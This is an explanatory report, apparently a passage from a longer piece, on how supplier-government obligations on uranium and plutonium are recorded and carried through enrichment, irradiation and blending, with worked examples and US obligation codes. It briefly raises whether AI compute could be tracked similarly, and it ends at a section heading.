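# Obligated nuclear material: how supplier conditions are tracked, and whether AI chips and compute could be tracked the same way

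## Supplier conditions on uranium and why they are kept in accounts

Obligated nuclear material is uranium, plutonium or thorium that its holder may use only on terms set by a foreign supplier government. The main term is that the material be used for peaceful purposes. The nuclear trade calls these terms, taken together, an obligation or a flag. The holder records the flag in its accounts as a code next to the quantity of material it applies to. Material without foreign terms is called unobligated.

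Processing plants mix uranium from many mines, and afterwards nobody can tell one country's uranium from another's. Supplier governments therefore track quantities in ledgers, under rules that cover what happens when the material changes form, changes hands or gets used up. A newer question is whether similar bookkeeping could track AI chips, or the hours of computing they provide, across owners and borders.

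### From the mine to the reactor

Mines and mills turn ore into uranium oxide (U3O8), which they ship to a conversion plant. The plant converts the oxide to uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas with mild heating. Natural uranium contains only 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. An enrichment plant raises that share, to about 3 to 5% for ordinary reactor fuel. Uranium enriched above the natural level but below 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU). Uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched uranium and is used in nuclear weapons and naval reactors. A fabrication plant makes the LEU into fuel assemblies. In the reactor, some of the uranium splits and some turns into plutonium. The spent fuel goes into storage as waste or to a reprocessing plant, which recovers the plutonium and remaining uranium for further use.

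Few countries do all of this at home. *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015), from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, counted conversion plants in five countries and commercial enrichment plants in seven; fabrication plants were more widespread. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium and has it converted in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in the United Kingdom. The same route already appears in DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, part of an annual report for 2000–01, so it is better read as an example of the general pattern than as a current route.

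American reactors also use uranium from many countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Material* (2016) that only 6% of the 57 million pounds of uranium delivered to US reactors in 2015 was of US origin. Australia and Canada together supplied 47%, and Kazakhstan, Russia and Uzbekistan 37%. Operators of conversion and enrichment plants feed in batches from different owners as the work requires, then credit each customer with a share of the output.

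### How an agreement creates an obligation

The legal source of a flag is a nuclear cooperation agreement, a treaty between the supplier and the recipient. American ones are called "123 agreements", after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and US law requires one for exports of reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 in force, with 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. Australia has 25 agreements covering 43 countries and exports uranium only within that network, according to DFAT's *Australia's network of nuclear cooperation agreements*. Canada also requires an agreement for major nuclear exports, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Non-proliferation*.

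These lists change. GAO counted 22 American agreements in 2016, among them agreements with Egypt and South Africa, and neither country is on the current list. (Conditions on material already delivered can outlast the agreement that created them.)

A cooperation agreement sets out rights and duties but leaves most of the bookkeeping to an administrative arrangement, which the two countries' nuclear authorities negotiate. Canada and Australia signed their agreement in March 1981 and the matching arrangement in May 1982, according to the table in the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *International agreements*. Without an arrangement, an agreement can be in force but never operate. DFAT's 2000–01 report noted that this had happened with Australia's agreements with Egypt and the Philippines, both of which had been in force for more than a decade.

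Australia's arrangements are confidential and have less than treaty status, so outsiders can read what Australia requires of a partner but not the accounting procedures. GAO's auditors saw parts of the American arrangements with Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community, which handles nuclear matters for the European Union's 27 members). GAO found that under the arrangements with Australia, Canada and Euratom, the United States reports its holdings for the whole country, not for each plant.

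Under the treaty between Canada and the United Kingdom, in force since 31 December 2020, the two governments exchange written notifications before a shipment, and the material then falls under the treaty (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2023). The treaty also covers nuclear material that the recipient later derives from the shipment, including plutonium that forms in a reactor. From then on, the supplier has a balance that the recipient must be able to account for. Every year, each government sends the other an inventory list of everything it holds under the treaty.

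A batch can collect several flags as it is processed. Australian uranium that a US plant enriches becomes US-obligated as well, and DFAT notes that its later use must satisfy both agreements. As an illustration, GAO describes a batch that ends up with Australian, Canadian, Euratom and Japanese flags, one from each stage of processing. The Canadian step is doubtful, because the World Nuclear Association reports that Canada adds no flag to foreign uranium that comes in for conversion and leaves again, and Canada's treaty with the United Kingdom makes an exception for material from conversion plants. US policy is broader, with conversion, enrichment and fabrication in the United States all bringing material under the relevant US agreement.

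### What Australia, Canada and the United States require

According to the World Nuclear Association, the important obligations in nuclear trade come from these three countries. All three rely on IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting checks, surveillance and inspections the agency uses to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They also distinguish the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, from all other countries.

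The Australian column of the table follows DFAT's *Australia's Uranium Export Policies*. The Canadian column follows Canada's treaty with the United Kingdom; Canada's other agreements are worded differently. The American column gives the criteria that US law sets for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, following the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026).

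| Condition | Australia | Canada (treaty with the UK) | United States (Section 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | No military or explosive use | Exclusively peaceful; no nuclear weapons or explosive devices | No explosive device or other military purpose |
| Safeguards | IAEA safeguards, over the whole programme in non-weapon states | Safeguards under each country's IAEA agreement | IAEA safeguards over the whole programme; safeguards on transferred items in perpetuity |
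| Retransfer to a third country | Prior consent | Prior written consent; standing consent for natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium to listed countries | Prior consent |
| Reprocessing | Prior consent | Consent written into the treaty, for a described energy programme | Prior approval |
| Enrichment | Prior consent at 20% or more | Prior written consent at 20% or more | Prior approval at any level |
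| Physical protection | Internationally agreed standards | At least the IAEA's published recommendations | Recipient must maintain security |
| If IAEA safeguards stop | Fall-back safeguards or contingency arrangements | Recipient must arrange equivalent safeguards without delay | No separate fall-back criterion; right to demand the material back if the recipient ends its safeguards agreement |

In the enrichment row, the Australian and Canadian consent rights apply once enrichment reaches 20%, but American law requires approval before a partner enriches US-supplied uranium to any level.

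Suppliers also define peaceful use differently. Australia's list of military uses includes weapons and explosive devices, military reactors, naval propulsion, depleted-uranium munitions and the production of tritium (a form of hydrogen that boosts nuclear warheads). The operative clause of the Canadian treaty names only weapons and explosive devices, though a general commitment to exclusively peaceful cooperation precedes it. This difference could matter a good deal to a navy that wants reactor fuel.

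Supplier governments can give consent case by case or in advance. In August 1978 the US Department of Energy notified Congress of a Japanese request to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing, the first test of a new American approval procedure. Japan continued to need such approvals until 1988, when a revised agreement gave it thirty years' advance consent to ship spent fuel to Europe. India has American consent to reprocess, provided it does so in a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. Australia has given Euratom and Japan standing consent to reprocess. The industry much prefers these blanket consents. The World Nuclear Association writes that some utilities find it unacceptable for a supplier government to judge their fuel policy, and that they avoid obligated uranium where they can. The association is a lobby describing its own members' complaints, but its account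 does explain why obligations can affect which uranium a buyer wants to hold.

Parts of the World Nuclear Association's 2015 summary are out of date. It gave April 2026 as the expiry date of the US–Euratom agreement, but Kerr and Nikitin write that the agreement renews automatically for five-year periods after that date. It also listed Switzerland among the partners with Australia's standing consent to reprocess, but DFAT now names only Euratom and Japan. The core conditions are the same in the current documents.

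The supplier chooses its customers before any of these conditions applies. Australia sells uranium only to countries that have joined the NPT and have in force both an IAEA safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access. It made an exception in 2012 for India, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. Only India's civil facilities, all of them under IAEA safeguards, may use Australian uranium.

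### Obligation, origin, ownership and location

An Australian flag on a quantity of uranium records that Australia's conditions apply to it. The uranium often came from Australia, but the flag doesn't record that. The flag and at least three other attributes of the uranium can change independently of each other.

Uranium has both a mining origin and a customs origin. Its mining origin is the country where it was mined and milled, and later processing does not change this. Its customs origin is the country where it last underwent what a customs authority considers a substantial transformation. The World Nuclear Association gives the example of Namibian uranium oxide that a French plant converts to UF6. Some customs authorities may treat the UF6 as French, but Canada does not consider conversion a substantial transformation and will still treat it as Namibian. If a British plant then enriches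 it, its customs origin becomes British.

The country uranium comes from does not by itself determine what obligation it carries. Namibia and Uzbekistan had no cooperation agreement with the United States when GAO reported in 2016, so their uranium arrived there unobligated. Kazakhstan and Russia did have agreements, but Energy Department officials told GAO that both had sent uranium outside them, and that material was unobligated too. Uranium enriched in the United States can also carry a foreign obligation. The only enrichment plant operating there at the time, run by the European-owned company URENCO in New Mexico, used foreign technology, so all the LEU it made was foreign-obligated.

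Contracts determine who owns uranium. Two utilities with uranium on opposite sides of the Atlantic can trade title to their stocks to avoid shipping them, and each stock keeps its flag. Owners can also exchange the flags on two equivalent stocks without transferring title or moving the material. This is called a flag swap.

These accounts record location by material balance area, a defined area for which the operator measures and records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or is present. It may be a whole plant or part of one. From the UF6 stage onward, this is the location used for safeguards. Within one area, uranium of the same category and similar enrichment is fully interchangeable, and the accounts do not record which supplier's conditions apply to which cylinder.

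### Why a balance can stand in for the atoms

Uranium is fungible, meaning that one quantity can replace another that meets the same specification. All U3O8 of the standard industrial grade is interchangeable, and so is all natural UF6. The World Nuclear Association compares a processing plant to a bank, where a customer who pays in banknotes can later withdraw the same amount in different notes. Similarly, a utility that delivers Canadian uranium to an enrichment plant receives LEU of the right quantity and grade that is recorded as Canadian, whichever mine the atoms came from.

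Two conventions keep such balances accurate through processing. Under equivalence, when obligated material can no longer be identified in a mixture, its flag passes to an equal quantity of the same kind of material. Under proportionality, the share of a process's output that carries a flag is the same as the share of its input that did.

Unlike dollars in a bank, kilograms of uranium are not all equally valuable. A kilogram of enriched uranium is worth far more, to a utility or to a weapons programme, than a kilogram of natural uranium. DFAT therefore rules out any substitution by lower-quality material, so a holder cannot discharge an obligation on enriched uranium with the same weight of natural or depleted uranium. Uranium, unlike money, can also turn into other elements while it is on the books, including plutonium, so the accounts have to track the obligation from one element to another.

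An older worry is that an Australian atom might end up in a bomb. DFAT does not claim it can prevent that. It says the agreements exist to keep Australian uranium from adding anything to a military programme. If obligated uranium passes through a plant from which a government also draws military material, and the full obligated quantity comes out for civil use, the uranium has added to neither the quantity nor the quality of the military material. The argument is sound within its limits, but it depends entirely on the balance being right.

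### What the IAEA does and leaves to the suppliers

The governments that signed the agreements are responsible for enforcing the supplier conditions. DFAT notes that IAEA safeguards are generally not concerned with where material came from, and the agency takes no part in enforcing those conditions. There are limited exceptions under certain safeguards agreements made outside the NPT. In a country with comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA verifies the whole declared stock, both obligated and unobligated, and checks whether any is missing. Australia and its partner settle whether a given tonne needed Australia's consent before it crossed a border.

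Suppliers still rely heavily on the IAEA. Their treaties make IAEA safeguards a condition of supply. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which keeps Australia's accounts, uses several inputs, including the IAEA's conclusions about each country, partners' reports, shipping documents, and calculations of how much material a process should have lost, consumed or produced. Recipient countries also use the same plant records to meet their obligations to both the IAEA and their suppliers. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, for instance, maintains the national accounting system used for reports to the IAEA and also administers Canada's arrangements with its trading partners.

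The flags matter most in the nuclear-weapon states. A non-weapon state that has joined the NPT has already promised to keep all its nuclear material out of weapons, and the IAEA checks all of it, so a supplier's peaceful-use condition largely repeats that promise. A weapon state has made no such promise, accepts IAEA safeguards voluntarily, and may lawfully run a military programme alongside its civil one. In the United States, the flag therefore distinguishes uranium that may go to military use from uranium that may not, and the government relies on a national database of nuclear material to show its partners which is which.

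## Assigning an obligation to material

The national database is the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). The Department of Energy runs it jointly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants in the United States. For imported uranium, the first entry starts with the supplier's government, before the uranium moves.

### The supplier's notice

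The foreign government sends the US government a prior notification. Hembree's *Obligations Accounting*, a set of training slides from the NMMSS staff, lists three assurances that go with it: the material will fall under the cooperation agreement on arrival, the recipient has authority to hold it, and the recipient accepts responsibility for protecting it. The US government acknowledges the notification, and the foreign government later sends a second notice to confirm. If the uranium also carries a third country's conditions, that country gets a confirmation too.

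The notice goes to the State Department and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration. The Energy Department or the NRC then informs the plant. NMMSS also receives the notice, and its staff match it with the plant's own report of the shipment. Hembree and Myers's *Obligations Accounting*, an earlier set of slides with the same title, calls this check transit matching.

Much of this is routine. Martyn's *Foreign Obligations* reproduces a 2013 message in which the NRC forwarded two Euratom notices to an American company. The notices gave shipment dates, quantities and any third-country obligations. They were part of an annual forecast the company had already agreed to receive, so the NRC asked for a reply only if the company had concerns.

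In Canada, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) normally printed the obligation code on the import licence under its *Guidance for Accounting and Reporting of Nuclear Material*. Material counted as unobligated if the CNSC had sent no notice. *Safeguards and nuclear material accountancy* (2018) has since replaced that guidance. American rules also make the government responsible for telling the holder what obligations apply. A plant cannot detect an Australian obligation by examining the uranium, so if a notice did not arrive, the plant could record obligated uranium as unobligated in good faith.

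### The entry on the transaction form

The plant reports the shipment to NMMSS on DOE/NRC Form 741, the Nuclear Material Transaction Report. Foreign shippers do not file this form, so an American importer fills in the shipper's half as well as its own. The NRC's *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports*, revised in August 2020, reserve blocks 17 to 21 for obligations. Block 17 is for the line number, block 18 for a two-character obligation code, block 19 for the type of material, and block 20 for the weight of the obligated element. Block 21 is for the weight of the obligated isotope and is used only for enriched uranium.

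Suppose a European plant ships 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, which contains 40 kg of uranium-235. Euratom has made the whole shipment subject to its agreement with the United States, and its notice adds that 600 kg also carries Australia's conditions. The importer would enter two lines:

| Line (block 17) | Obligation code (18) | Material type (19) | Uranium, grams (20) | Uranium-235, grams (21) |
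|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 (Australia and Euratom) | Enriched uranium | 600,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 33 (Euratom) | Enriched uranium | 400,000 | 16,000 |

The importer takes the code, the material type and the amount from the government's notice. If it later sends some of the uranium to another American plant, the government issues no new notice. The shipping plant assigns the codes from its own records, and the receiving plant enters the same codes. The total obligated weight of any material type cannot exceed the weight of that material in the shipment.

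NMMSS keeps obligation balances for six materials: natural uranium, depleted uranium, enriched uranium, plutonium, thorium and uranium-233 (a fissile isotope made from thorium). Plants report natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms and the rest in grams.

For enriched uranium, the obligation attaches to the fissile isotope, which is nearly always uranium-235. The figure in block 20 is the weight of uranium that contains the obligated isotope. Uranium weight alone would be a poor measure because the share of uranium-235 in enriched uranium varies so much. At the end of 2012, according to Hembree and Myers, the United States held 16,070 tonnes of Canadian-obligated enriched uranium containing 227 tonnes of uranium-235. That is an average of 1.4%, well below the 3 to 5% in fresh reactor fuel, presumably because the balance included a lot of used fuel. The NRC restricts obligated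 uranium-235 to uranium enriched to 5% or less unless the government approves a higher level.

### From mining origin to obligation

Until 1 October 2003, NRC rules required American plants to report every receipt or transfer of source material (natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) mined outside the United States. But the cooperation agreements required the government to report a different range of material to its partners. The NRC concluded in *Source Material Reporting Under International Agreements* (2003) that records based on national origin "no longer adequately serve this purpose" and told plants to report foreign obligations instead.

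The old records included foreign uranium that no partner had attached conditions to. They could also omit uranium mined in the United States that had come under an agreement because it was processed abroad.

Since 1979 the database had labelled foreign material with a Country Control Number, made up of four two-character codes. Hembree and Myers explain that some governments were attaching obligations at conversion, fabrication, reprocessing or even storage, and the four codes had no room for these. A longer number might have solved that problem. But the number also did not work well for material that became obligated because of the equipment that processed it, and tracking that material required a record of the obligation itself.

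The change made little difference to the paperwork. Plants were filing about 36,500 transaction reports a year, and the two companies that filed most of the reports on foreign-origin source material expected to file about 855 fewer. Importers and exporters had also been stating obligations on their licence applications since a rule change in 2000. Setting the opening balances was harder. The government had to notify each plant of its opening obligated balance, and every later balance is that figure plus the transactions since, so an error at the start would carry forward until somebody found it.

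### Several flags on one batch

In GAO's illustration, the batch with four flags starts as Australian uranium. It then gains a Canadian flag at conversion, a European flag at enrichment and a Japanese flag at fuel fabrication, because of the technology of the plants that process it. GAO had not analysed the agreements these suppliers have with each other.

NMMSS has a single code for each combination of the four flags, so American plants do not enter the flags separately. The table gives a selection of codes from the NRC's list as of December 2018. In the table, "Urenco technology" replaces the list's "LES Centrifuge Enrichment". LES is Louisiana Energy Services, the Urenco subsidiary that runs the New Mexico plant.

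| Code | Obligation |
|---|---|
| 31 | Australia |
| 32 | Canada |
| 33 | Euratom |
| 34 | Japan |
| 87 | Australia, Canada |
| 91 | Australia, Euratom |
| 84 | Australia, Euratom, Japan |
| 88 | Australia, Canada, Euratom |
| 90 | Urenco technology |
| 94 | Urenco technology, Canada |
| 77 | Australia, Canada, Euratom, Japan, Urenco technology |
| WR | Former Soviet weapons material |

If GAO's batch came to the United States straight from the mine, it would go under code 31. After conversion it would be 87, and after enrichment 88. The list has no code for the finished fuel, which carries all four flags. The only code that includes all four governments also includes Urenco's technology. The NRC tells plants to ask the NMMSS staff when they need a code that is not listed.

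A kilogram under code 91 is subject to both Australia's and Euratom's conditions, so it belongs in both partners' balances. Adding those balances together would count it twice.

The number of codes grows quickly as partners and combinations are added. The list had 32 codes in September 2010 and 45 by December 2018, of which 29 were combinations. Martyn put "too many codes" first among the problems of tracking obligations when the list was still short. Both sets of NMMSS training slides mislabel code 87 as Australia/Japan, which is code 81. The NRC's *Foreign Obligation Codes* gives code 87 as Australia/Canada. The 2018 list is also out of date in one respect, because it still counts the United Kingdom as part of Euratom. The NRC has since revised its export rules to name the United Kingdom separately.

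Partners have codes of their own, which American plants have to translate. Martyn's slides set out how:

| Partner's code | Meaning in the partner's accounts | American code |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom S | Australia, Euratom | 91 |
| Euratom T | Australia, United States, Euratom | 91 |
| Euratom A | United States, Euratom | 33 |
| Japan C | Canada | 82 (Canada, Japan) |
| Japan U | United States | 34 (Japan) |

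The American flag is removed when the uranium reaches the United States, since the American list covers only what the country owes to others. Japan's flag is added at the same time because the United States now has an obligation to Japan. Japan also separates American-obligated items received before its 1988 agreement with the United States from those received after it, but both become code 34. An American balance therefore cannot be converted back into the partner's original codes.

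### Flags from equipment and technology

A plant can also add an obligation to uranium that arrived without one. Some American plants have accepted foreign equipment, technology or non-nuclear material that carries an obligation. The NRC normally makes such a plant responsible for adding that obligation to the nuclear material it processes with the item. Letters between the NRC and the plant, rather than a general rule, typically set when and how the plant does this.

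The Urenco enrichment plant near Eunice, New Mexico, is the main American case. It uses European centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The United States signed the Washington Agreement with Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in 1992 to allow the technology into the country. The agreement's Article III restricts the use of both the technology and certain material produced with it (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The NRC therefore requires that material produced with Urenco's technology be tracked and used only for peaceful purposes.

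Uranium from an American mine can therefore enter the New Mexico plant unobligated and leave it under code 90. Australian uranium would leave under code 93, which combines Australia's obligation with the technology's. The technology's obligation applies even if the plant's owners never owned the uranium.

This goes beyond the NRC's 2003 rule, which defined foreign obligations as commitments under Section 123 cooperation agreements. The current instructions treat the Washington Agreement as a separate source of tracking duties. The WR code comes from another source, an agreement with Russia on uranium taken from Soviet nuclear weapons and diluted into reactor fuel. The United States reports imports, exports and use of that material to Russia under the agreement.

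Equipment also affects how the United States reports obligated holdings to its partners. Hembree and Myers note that the American report to Japan lists these holdings by equipment, while reports to other countries list them by type of material.

### Toll processing

Much of the world's uranium goes through toll processing, in which a plant converts, enriches or fabricates a customer's uranium for a fee and returns the product. Supplier governments disagree on whether this work alone creates an obligation. According to a 2015 World Nuclear Association summary, the United States treated all three kinds of work as creating one, while Canada exempted toll conversion.

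Canada has since moved partway towards the American position. Under the CNSC's *REGDOC-2.13.2, Import and Export, Version 2*, foreign uranium that arrives for commercial processing without a foreign obligation becomes subject to Canada's agreement with the recipient country when it is exported. The change appears to date from 2016. *CNSC publishes revised guidance on imports/exports of nuclear and nuclear related items* (International Trade Compliance Update, September 2016) noted that the commission had changed how it evaluated exports of foreign-origin uranium. The CNSC has since put a third version of REGDOC-2.13.2 out for consultation.

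The Canadian rule applies only to uranium that does not already carry an obligation. Australian uranium arrives in Canada with one, so toll conversion should still add nothing to it, and the Canadian step in GAO's illustration remains doubtful. Namibian uranium shipped directly to the United States would arrive unobligated, at least on the terms GAO described in 2016. If a Canadian plant converts it first, it arrives with a Canadian obligation. If Urenco then enriches it in New Mexico, it leaves under code 94, with two sets of conditions that did not apply when it left the mine.

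### How material comes to be unobligated

Material in the accounts is unobligated by default, and uranium from an American mine starts out unobligated. Imported uranium can too, as Uzbek and Namibian uranium did when GAO reported. If the exporting country has no cooperation agreement with the United States, it has no treaty under which to attach conditions, so the plant has nothing to enter in block 18.

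Uranium may arrive without an obligation flag even if the country it comes from has an agreement with the United States, as some from Kazakhstan and Russia had. The code list still includes Russia, as entry 36 and in seven combinations, for material that does come under its agreement. Kazakhstan has no code, though it had an agreement in force. Hembree and Myers explain part of this pattern. Most American agreements are reciprocal on paper, but when they wrote their slides, the government had been required to track material for only six partners: Australia, Canada, China, Euratom, Japan and Switzerland.

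The government can also make unobligated LEU from its own weapons stocks. It takes highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and dilutes it with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, a process called downblending.

According to an earlier GAO report, LEU counts as unobligated only if neither the uranium nor the technology that enriched it carries a foreign obligation. Unobligated natural uranium can therefore become obligated when it is enriched, which is one reason unobligated LEU became scarce in the United States.

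## Carrying obligations through mixing, enrichment and reactor use

An importer that has recorded 40 tonnes of uranium under Australia's code usually sends it to a plant that mixes it with other uranium. The output differs from the input in enrichment, chemical form or even element. Two accounting rules, equivalence and proportionality, determine which outputs carry the Australian obligation and how much of each does.

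### What the two rules require

When obligated material loses its identity in mixing, DFAT applies the principle of equivalence, so the obligation passes to an equivalent quantity of material. The holder can work out that quantity by calculation, by measurement or from the plant's operating parameters.

Civil nuclear plants in the European Union follow *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), issued by the European Commission, whose inspectors check nuclear material for Euratom. The regulation defines equivalence more broadly than DFAT does. A flag on one quantity of material may pass to another if the two meet criteria on quantity, category, isotopic composition, physical form, chemical form and material state (fresh, irradiated, waste or irrecoverable). The definition does not require the material to have lost its identity, so it also covers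 exchanges between stocks that are never mixed.

Australia has worded its limit on substitution in two ways. Under an earlier official submission, reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality*, a holder could not replace a batch with one of a different category, such as enriched uranium with natural uranium. DFAT later said that a holder could not replace material with lower-quality material. Uranium enriched to 3% and uranium enriched to 5% are both LEU, so a holder could replace the 5% material with the 3% material under the earlier wording, but arguably not under the later one.

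Under the proportionality principle, every output of a process carries the same obligated share as the input. The Euratom definition applies this to product, by-product, waste and losses. Otherwise, an operator could assign the obligation to whichever output it valued least.

### Enriching 100 tonnes of natural uranium

Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, of which 40 tonnes is Australian-obligated. (Weights here are for the uranium alone, without the fluorine in the UF6.) The feed contains 0.711% uranium-235. The plant makes LEU at 4.5% and leaves depleted uranium, called tails, at 0.25%.

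Enrichment destroys neither uranium nor uranium-235, so both must balance. Let F, P and T be the weights of feed, product and tails, and xf, xp and xt their shares of uranium-235:

F = P + T

F·xf = P·xp + T·xt

Replacing T with F − P in the second line and solving for P gives the weight of the product:

P = F(xf − xt)/(xp − xt) = 100 × (0.711 − 0.25)/(4.5 − 0.25) ≈ 10.85 tonnes

The other 89.15 tonnes is tails. Since 40% of the feed was obligated, 40% of each output is obligated too.

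| | Uranium, tonnes | Of which obligated | Uranium-235, kg | Of which obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100.00 | 40.00 | 711 | 284 |
| LEU at 4.5% | 10.85 | 4.34 | 488 | 195 |
| Tails at 0.25% | 89.15 | 35.66 | 223 | 89 |

The obligated share is 40% whether measured by total uranium or by uranium-235, because all the feed had the same enrichment. If the operator could have assigned the whole obligation to the tails, all 10.85 tonnes of LEU would have been free of Australia's conditions, and the books would still have shown 40 tonnes of obligated uranium.

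In the example, 89% of the flagged uranium ends up as tails. Australia's balances show a similar pattern. *Bilateral Safeguards*, a report by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), states that Australian-obligated material overseas at the end of 2020 included 140,687 tonnes of depleted uranium and 19,918 tonnes of LEU. That is about seven tonnes of depleted uranium for each tonne of LEU, compared with about eight in the example. The ratio depends on the enrichment of the product and the tails, which varied over the decades of production covered by the national balance.

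An enrichment plant runs continuously on feed from many customers, so at any moment some of the uranium is partway between feed and product. ASNO listed uranium in enrichment plants separately, at 29,918 tonnes. The obligated quantity shrinks at this stage. The 2021 figures in ASNO's *Bilateral Safeguards* show transfers of 2,474 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium to enrichment plants and 327 tonnes to fuel fabrication plants. These were different batches, but the drop is about the size that enrichment would produce. Another 841 tonnes went to the United Kingdom for deconversion, which turns UF6 back into an oxide. Plants mostly deconvert tails before storing them, so reactors probably won't use this obligated uranium soon.

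### From reactor fuel to plutonium

A fabrication plant makes the 10.85 tonnes of LEU into fuel, and a reactor irradiates it. How much plutonium forms depends on the type of reactor and how long the fuel stays in it. At an illustrative 10 kg per tonne, the spent fuel contains about 108 kg of plutonium. By proportionality, 40% of that plutonium, about 43 kg, is Australian-obligated.

DFAT says this plutonium is one reason for tracking "obligated material" instead of Australian uranium. If the flag covered only uranium, a reactor operator could turn flagged uranium into unflagged plutonium just by running the reactor.

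Meanwhile the uranium balance falls. If irradiation uses up 55 kg of uranium per tonne of fuel, also an illustrative figure, the accounts change as follows:

| | Before irradiation | After irradiation | Of which obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 10.85 t | 10.25 t | 4.10 t |
| Plutonium | none | 108 kg | 43 kg |

The rest has mostly split into lighter elements such as caesium and strontium, which are not nuclear material in these accounts. The operator therefore subtracts about 239 kg from the Australian uranium balance and adds 43 kg to the Australian plutonium balance.

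Operators calculate the plutonium figure because they cannot weigh plutonium inside a fuel assembly. Euratom operators report the calculated changes no later than when the irradiated fuel leaves the reactor's material balance area. Until then, flagged plutonium can be in the core without its own entry in the accounts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005), written for the previous regulation, show the entries for a batch of fuel under obligation code C. When the fuel first leaves the core, the operator records a loss of 958 grams of uranium, including 700 grams of uranium-235, and a gain of 306 grams of plutonium, also under code C. When the fuel later goes back into the reactor, the operator reverses both entries to avoid counting the 306 grams twice. At the final discharge, the operator records a loss of 3,379 grams of uranium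 and a gain of 734 grams of plutonium.

These entries are for a single batch, and a reactor core holds many. The 43 kg figure is based on the assumption that flagged and unflagged fuel spent the same time in the reactor under the same conditions. If the fabrication plant had put the 4.34 flagged tonnes into particular assemblies, and the reactor operator had removed those early, the obligated plutonium would be less than 40% of the total.

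At a reprocessing plant, the fuel again becomes impossible to tell apart from other fuel it is mixed with. Suppose the plant dissolves it together with an equal amount of similar but unobligated spent fuel. The mixture contains about 217 kg of plutonium. The obligated share has halved to 20%, but the obligated quantity is still 43 kg.

American accounts make an exception for uranium from former Soviet weapons, which carries the code WR. Once a reactor has irradiated the fresh fuel, the NRC has the plant delete the WR code from its balance, so the code does not pass to the plutonium produced in the fuel.

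### Uranium weight or uranium-235 weight

Counting by uranium and counting by uranium-235 gave the same share at the enrichment plant, but they give different shares when a plant blends uranium of different enrichments.

Suppose a plant blends 60 kg of obligated uranium at 3% with 40 kg of unobligated uranium at 5%. The obligated part contains 1.8 kg of uranium-235 and the unobligated part 2.0 kg. The result is 100 kg at 3.8%.

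| Basis for the share | Obligated share | Obligated uranium | Uranium-235 in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uranium | 60% | 60.0 kg | 2.28 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 47.4% | 47.4 kg | 1.80 kg |

Tracking the obligation by total uranium keeps the supplier's balance at 60 kg but adds 0.48 kg of uranium-235 that came from somebody else. Tracking it by uranium-235 keeps the balance at the original 1.8 kg of uranium-235, now held in a smaller amount of more enriched uranium.

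The supplier does not always gain from counting by total uranium. Suppose the flags were reversed, so that the 40 kg at 5% was obligated and the 60 kg at 3% was not. Counting by total uranium would then leave the supplier with 40 kg at 3.8%, which contains 1.52 kg of uranium-235 instead of 2.0 kg. This is the same weight of lower-quality uranium, which is hard to reconcile with Australia's bar on lower-quality substitutes. Counting by uranium-235 would leave the supplier with 52.6 kg at 3.8%, which contains the full 2.0 kg of uranium-235.

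The gap widens as the difference between the two enrichments grows. If a plant dilutes 1 kg of unobligated weapons uranium at 90% with 20 kg of obligated tails at 0.25%, it gets 21 kg of LEU at about 4.5%. The blend is 95% obligated by total uranium but only about 5% by uranium-235. A government that wanted unobligated LEU from old warheads would avoid the problem by diluting their uranium with unobligated tails.

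American accounts attach the obligation to the uranium-235. An American plant that blended the original 60 kg and 40 kg would therefore report 1.8 kg of obligated uranium-235 and 47.4 kg of uranium containing it, whichever supplier's obligation the uranium carried.

The Euratom regulation requires operators to report both the total uranium weight and the uranium-235 weight of enriched uranium, but its definition of proportionality does not specify which weight determines the share. An example in the Commission's 2005 guidelines suggests that the uranium-235 weight does. In the example, an operator moves about 271 kg of LEU from three other obligation codes to code A after a blending operation, and all three entries list a uranium-235 weight of zero.

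Such entries make sense if the flags stay with the uranium-235 and only the uranium weights need correcting. In the 60 kg and 40 kg blend, the operator would move 12.6 kg of uranium, but no uranium-235, from the obligated balance to the unobligated one. If it counted by total uranium, it would have to do the opposite and move 0.48 kg of uranium-235 but no uranium. This is an inference from one example in non-binding guidance, but the new regulation keeps the same type of entry, and its stated purpose is to balance total uranium after blending.

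DFAT mentions neither basis in its published statements of the two rules. ASNO publishes its balances in tonnes, which suits a national total but does not settle how a plant should divide a blend. The confidential administrative arrangements presumably specify how to do that.

### Mixing under a code

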